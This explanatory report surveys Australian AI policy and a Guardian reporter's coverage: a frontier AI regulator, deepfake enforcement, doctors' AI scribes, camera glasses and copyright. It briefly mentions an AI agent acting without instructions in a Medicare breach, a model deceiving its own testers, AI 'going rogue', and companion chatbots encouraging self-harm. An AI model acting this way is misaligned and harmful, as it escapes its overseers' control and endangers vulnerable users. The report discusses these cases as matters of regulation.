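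The same day, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties that the government would add to the AI Standards. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that frontier companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, and notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. They would also have to allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety and security frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. The regulator could impose heavy penalties on companies that failed to comply.

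Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). This would remedy the institute's main weakness, because a regulator that could impose penalties would be able to act on the institute's findings.

The review also recommended that agencies consider changing the criminal law, with options such as a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Serious crimes usually require a person who meant to do wrong or knew the risk, and there may be no such person when an AI agent acts without instructions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether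 OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. If OpenAI had broken no law, that would be the clearest example yet of a gap in the existing laws on which the National AI Plan relied.

The November duties resemble the guardrails of 2024 in places, but they apply to far fewer companies.

| | Mandatory guardrails (2024) | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including some or all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
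| Testing | Companies test and monitor their systems, then certify that they comply | Companies allow independent assessment |
| Faults and incidents | Companies tell others in the supply chain | Companies tell the government |
| People affected by AI | Companies tell them about it and let them challenge the results | No such duty |
| Enforcement | Undecided, with three legal routes on offer | A new regulator with heavy penalties |

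In effect, the government brought back the part of the 2024 proposals that dealt with general-purpose AI, made it stricter for the biggest developers and left out the rest. The woman the supermarket's hiring program rejected would gain almost nothing, because neither the supermarket nor the software company develops frontier models, so neither would have any of the six duties. If the program ran on a frontier model, that model's developer would have to manage its major risks, but would not have to give her an explanation or reconsider her application.

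The boundary may also cause trouble among developers. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government defines frontier companies as those that develop the most technologically advanced models. That definition might exclude a smaller model that someone has adapted for hacking, or a powerful model that anyone can download but whose developer has no business in Australia.

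It is similarly unclear what companies must report. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reports of "misaligned" behaviour as well as cyber incidents, but the announced duty mentions only incidents. A company might discover that its model had deceived the company's own testers without breaking into anything. Burke spoke of reporting whenever AI "goes rogue", which seems to include that case, but the bill will have to settle it. A duty on companies also cannot ensure that officials act quickly once they know. OpenAI sent its notice to a general public inbox, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show there were also delays in Canberra.

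Supporters of the plan made a case much like Charlton's. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, presented independent assessment as a way to improve security while leaving room for innovation. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, also backed the standards, but she thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain, with companies training models there. Her reasoning is plausible, since a country that only buys finished models has less leverage over how developers build them. But trying to attract those companies also gives the government a reason to regulate them less strictly.

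The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive said. The society wanted the government to set skill requirements for anyone who assesses high-risk models or investigates serious incidents. The question is fair because the government set the AI Safety Institute's original budget of $29.8 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, when the institute's job was to advise. Its assessments may now lead to penalties against some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to dispute them.

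None of the duties is law yet. The government had planned to take the AI Standards to state and territory leaders in August and to legislate early in 2027. When it added the safety duties on 10 November, it had still not set a date for introducing the bill.

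## Deepfakes, privacy and copyright in his reporting, 2023–2026

The government chose to rely on existing laws, which were strongest against sexual deepfakes, where Australia had both a regulator and a criminal offence. They gave much less protection to a patient whose doctor records the appointment, or to someone photographed by a stranger wearing smart glasses.

### Sexual deepfakes and the eSafety commissioner

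Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent is image-based abuse under Australian law, whether the image is real or a deepfake. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety commissioner order the person who posted it, or the site that hosts it, to take it down, normally within 24 hours. The Daily Aus' *For the first time, a man has been fined over deepfake porn* explains that the commissioner can seek fines against those who refuse. According to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*, the agency got more than 85 per cent of image-based abuse material removed in the previous financial year.

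In 2024 parliament also made it a federal crime to share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made the image. Other laws cover sexual images of children. The federal offence does not cover making a deepfake of an adult without sharing it, though some states have laws against that.

The best-known case began before that offence existed. Between late 2022 and October 2023, Anthony Rotondo made and posted 12 pornographic deepfakes of six Australian women, according to ACS's *Australian man fined $350k for making AI deepfakes*. The commissioner took him to the Federal Court. He disobeyed its orders, and Derrington fined him $10,000 on one charge of contempt. Rotondo later admitted breaking the Online Safety Act. In September 2025, Longbottom (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, ordered him to pay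 $343,500 plus costs, the first penalty of its kind in Australia. But the case took almost two years and was possible only because the commissioner knew who had posted the images.

Regulators can reach more people by acting against the software. Earlier that month, eSafety had formally warned a British company that ran two "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and students had used them to make images of classmates. The warning relied on an industry standard about child sexual exploitation material, so it would not have helped the adult women in the Rotondo case.

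Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, combined the two problems because the same business supplied the image generator and the place to publish the results. In January 2026 eSafety said that reports of sexualised Grok images had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks. Emails in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026) show that Ofcom, the British regulator, told the Australian commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, that it had urgently contacted X and xAI. She suggested that the two offices compare notes. Her office said it would order removals where images met the legal threshold, and that X already had a duty to detect and remove child exploitation material. By March it was warning that such material was particularly "systemic" on X, according to the OECD's *Australian Regulator Warns of AI-Generated Child Abuse Material on X* (2026).

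eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes allegations that some companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, had encouraged self-harm and disordered eating. It says many of these chatbots could hold sexually explicit conversations with children. Character.ai, one of the most popular, reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025.

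Industry bodies drafted six codes to deal with this and other material unsuitable for children. The commissioner registered them in September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*. A companion chatbot must now either be unable to produce sexually explicit material or check its users' ages. It must also offer crisis and mental health information. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to $49.5 million. In October 2025 the commissioner ordered four providers to explain how they protected children or face penalties of up to $825,000 a day. eSafety reports that some of the four have since improved their age checks.

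No Guardian story about Rotondo, the Grok images or companion chatbots has a confirmed Taylor byline. His July 2026 story on age checks covers the same codes as they apply to pornography sites. After eSafety monitored the 30 most popular sites, most of the major ones had introduced age checks, and the regulator planned to investigate whether people were using VPNs to avoid the checks. A chatbot company that relies on age checks could face the same problem, because a teenager who uses a VPN to appear overseas may never see the Australian version.

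### Doctors' AI scribes

Taylor's most substantial reporting on AI and privacy is about AI scribes, which record and transcribe a medical consultation, then use a language model to summarise it as draft notes. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the patient's record. Around 40 per cent of Australian general practitioners were using a scribe by November 2025, according to a poll by their professional college cited in *AI tools for doctors* (Howden, 2026).

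Taylor reported on the trend in March 2026, under a headline about whether doctors "trade care for convenience". *Off the record*, a report by the privacy advocacy group Digital Rights Watch, cites that story. In July he reported on government papers that the Guardian had obtained through a freedom of information request. Attwooll (2026), in *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries*, describes them as heavily redacted. They included a briefing for a Senate hearing in February and the agenda for an April meeting of the government's AI expert advisory group. Thousands of doctors were already using the product, but officials were privately concerned about data security, the accuracy of the language models and the possible cost to Medicare. The papers are not evidence that patients were injured.

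Patient advocates reported rising complaints about poor consent and pressure to accept the software. A notice at the reception desk may technically inform patients, but someone who has waited weeks for an appointment is in a weak position to object. Digital Rights Watch wants the privacy commissioner to issue guidance that includes a right to refuse without losing care. It also wants clinics to check what software companies do with recordings, and warns that removing names from health data gives only limited protection.

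Prictor (2026), in *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes*, raises the possibility that doctors could also face criminal liability. In some states it is a crime to record a private conversation without the consent of everyone in it, including any parent or interpreter taking part.

Accuracy depends partly on how carefully doctors check the drafts. A scribe can leave out a symptom or add something that nobody said. The doctor remains responsible for the record, but checking every line takes time, and most doctors bought the software to save time. Howden questions how much time the tools save. If the savings depend on doctors skimming the drafts, they also increase the risk of missed errors.

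Responsibility for scribes is divided. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices, Ahpra oversees health practitioners, and the privacy commissioner is responsible for personal information. A scribe is generally a medical device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment, but not if it only transcribes and summarises. A software update could therefore turn an unregulated product into a regulated one without the doctor noticing. In July, the TGA was still reviewing the use of scribes.

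This was an early test of the government's decision to leave AI to existing regulators. In his story on Charlton's AI safety speech, also from July, Taylor mentions that several agencies were coordinating on AI scribes. But scribes were in wide use before those agencies had settled which rules applied.

### Camera glasses

In August 2026 Taylor turned to smartglasses, which look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera and often an AI assistant. One story is about a man called Rhys, who received a photo that someone had secretly taken of him at a Melbourne café. Another reports that Kmart, a discount chain, had sold out of its own $89 camera glasses nationwide. *Smart glasses are going mainstream* (Weatherall and Stilinovic, 2026) puts the starting price of the Meta and Ray-Ban version at $337, so Kmart's price made camera glasses far easier to buy on impulse.

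Digital Rights Watch called the cheap glasses a "privacy nightmare". Kmart asked customers to use them responsibly and within the law, which left the problem to the wearers. Monash University's *Monash experts* reports that wearers are the people least likely to see a problem. Owners tended to regard smartglasses as useful and fashionable, while non-owners worried much more about privacy and about wearers taking advantage of others. People usually notice a raised phone and can object or turn away, but they may not realise that glasses are recording them.

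The law gave Rhys little protection. The Privacy Act mainly covers government agencies and businesses, not a private person taking photos for personal reasons. Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but they must show that they could reasonably expect privacy in the circumstances and that the other person acted intentionally or recklessly. A claim over a photo taken in a café would probably fail that test, while a claim over a covert recording in a changing room would be much stronger. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, doubts that the new right to sue would prevent the use of smartglasses in public places.

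Taylor's story on Rhys also covers the benefits of the glasses. For a blind person, they can describe a scene, read out a label or help with navigation while leaving both hands free. Digital Watch's *AI smart glasses give blind users new independence* describes how Emilee Schevers uses them to confirm traffic signals before crossing a road. The glasses also cost less than many specialised aids. However, reliability is a concern, especially at traffic lights, where a mistake could be dangerous.

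The attorney general, Michelle Rowland, asked the privacy commissioner in August to examine the risks of smart glasses, particularly to women and children. On 31 August she ruled out a ban because of the glasses' value for accessibility, according to *Smart glasses put women and girls at risk. Australia won't ban them*, a Women's Agenda opinion piece that disagrees with her. Accessibility is a good reason not to ban the glasses outright, but it does not settle what else the government should do. The glasses need a camera to read a menu aloud, but they do not need to keep the video. Rules on storage, or on a visible recording light that the wearer cannot disable, could protect bystanders while preserving most of the help for blind users.

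### The dispute over a text and data mining exception

To train a language model, a developer first collects and stores copies of an enormous number of books, articles, web pages and other works. Software breaks the text into tokens. The model repeatedly predicts missing or following tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error. The finished model usually does not hold a readable copy of each book, but the developer had to make copies to train it. Copyright law generally reserves copying for the owner, so the developer needs permission or an exception.

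Australia's copyright exceptions cover particular purposes, such as research, criticism and news reporting, and there is no general "fair use" defence like the one American developers rely on. A text and data mining exception would have let developers copy works for training without asking or paying. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested a narrower version. The title of Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* indicates that this would have been a form of "fair dealing", so the copying would still have had to be fair.

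The best-known Australian advocate of an exception was Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of Atlassian and the chair of the Tech Council of Australia. In a speech in July 2025 he called Australia's copyright laws "outdated" and said they were a barrier to companies that wanted to train or host models there, according to Open Forum's *Standing up to the AI steamroller*. Google and Microsoft had also asked the government for an exception. One practical argument for it is that no existing licence, or combination of licences, gives a developer enough certainty for large-scale training, as The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* points out. The works come from all over the world, and Australian licensing bodies can offer only some of them.

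The investment argument is weaker. Wolters Kluwer observes that if copyright were the first thing AI companies considered when choosing where to train, they would have moved to Japan or Singapore, which have the broadest exceptions. The Productivity Commission itself thought an exception was unlikely to affect whether Australians could use large models, because those models were already generally available.

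Creators objected to losing both payment and the power to refuse. According to The Nightly's *AI copyright laws to protect creatives from data mining*, Lucy Hayward, of the Australian Society of Authors, said an exception would give developers a "free pass" and legitimise theft that had already happened. When Farquhar renewed his argument in 2026, Dean Ormston, who runs the music rights organisation APRA AMCOS, replied that AI companies had had "every opportunity to negotiate" and had chosen not to (APRA AMCOS, 2026). In the *Open letter* published by ARIA, the recording industry's trade body, musicians and others also rejected a voluntary compensation fund, because a technology company could shut it down when it stopped being useful. They asked instead for licences through the legal system.

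Rowland ruled out the exception in October 2025, and the National AI Plan repeated the decision in December. The Productivity Commission also backed away from the exception that month. According to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*, the commission said in its final report that changing copyright law would be "premature" and recommended monitoring for three years, partly because a licensing market was already developing.

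Ruling out an exception preserved creators' rights but did not get anyone paid. Authors still had to find out that a developer had copied their books, and developers seldom publish lists of what they train on. Australian copyright law also has limited reach over copying done overseas, where most large models are trained. The European Union addresses this by placing copyright obligations on companies that sell models there, wherever the training happened. Wolters Kluwer raises that option for Australia but calls it a double-edged sword. The Strategist article proposes that developers pay for a permit to enter the Australian market, with the money going to creators through a separate fund. That would cover models trained overseas, but creators would probably lose the right to say no.

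In July 2026 Albanese went beyond defending existing law and promised that the AI Standards would give creators control over the use of their work and its price. "Anything less, is theft," he said, a line quoted approvingly in The Nightly's *Local media needs protection against big tech theft*. The Australian Society of Authors' *Government commits to copyright protections* (2026) welcomed the commitment after what the society's chair called "a very stressful time for authors". Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* describes the policy as requiring a licence in every case, but says payment will depend on technology that can reveal what is in the training data. The Senate committee had recommended in 2024 that developers disclose the works they use. Without such a duty, creators may have a right to payment but be unable to identify which companies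 owe them.

### Doctorow's alternative and the Guardian's own interest

Taylor's known copyright reporting comes from the beginning and end of this dispute. In August 2023 he reported on Google's request for an opt-out system, and in July 2026 he interviewed Cory Doctorow. Doctorow dislikes much of what AI companies do, but he does not think copyright reform is the answer. He told Taylor he would rather give workers stronger rights over how employers use AI, and over what creative workers produce.

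His reasoning, set out at length in his own essays, is about bargaining power. A new right to license training data is worth little to a writer whose publisher can demand it as a condition of the contract. The publisher collects the money and may then use AI to replace the writer. Employees are often even worse off, because Australian law generally gives the copyright in their work to the employer. A union agreement limiting the use of AI could protect them whoever owns the copyright.

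That is a serious objection to relying on copyright alone, but a weaker objection to having copyright. Freelance authors and songwriters often have no employer to bargain with. Some belong to organisations such as APRA AMCOS that already license work collectively, which gives them some of the bargaining power that Doctorow wants unions to provide. Australian labour rights would also do little about a foreign developer that copied books by people it never employed.

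In the interview, Doctorow also told Taylor that companies which replace staff with AI will lose knowledge they cannot quickly recover, because the people who had it will have moved on or retrained. He attributed the investment bubble partly to AI companies and their suppliers financing one another. His book on the subject uses the term "reverse centaur", which he explains to Lacy, in *Cory Doctorow*, as a person who serves as an accessory to a machine, doing whatever it cannot. A centaur chooses a tool and stays in charge of it. A GP who decides to use an AI scribe is a centaur, but would become a reverse centaur with the same scribe if the clinic shortened every appointment and left the GP to correct the software's notes. Copyright law would not help the GP with this, though employment law might.

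The Guardian has a financial interest in the copyright question. In February 2025 its owner, Guardian Media Group, announced an agreement under which OpenAI pays for ChatGPT to draw on Guardian journalism with attribution. The company benefits if AI developers have to pay publishers, and it also has a commercial relationship with one of those developers. Taylor's story about Google came out a year and a half before the agreement, so there was nothing to disclose. It is not established whether the Doctorow interview carried a disclosure. There is no evidence that the agreement influenced either story, and the second was an interview with a critic who thinks such payments are the wrong remedy.
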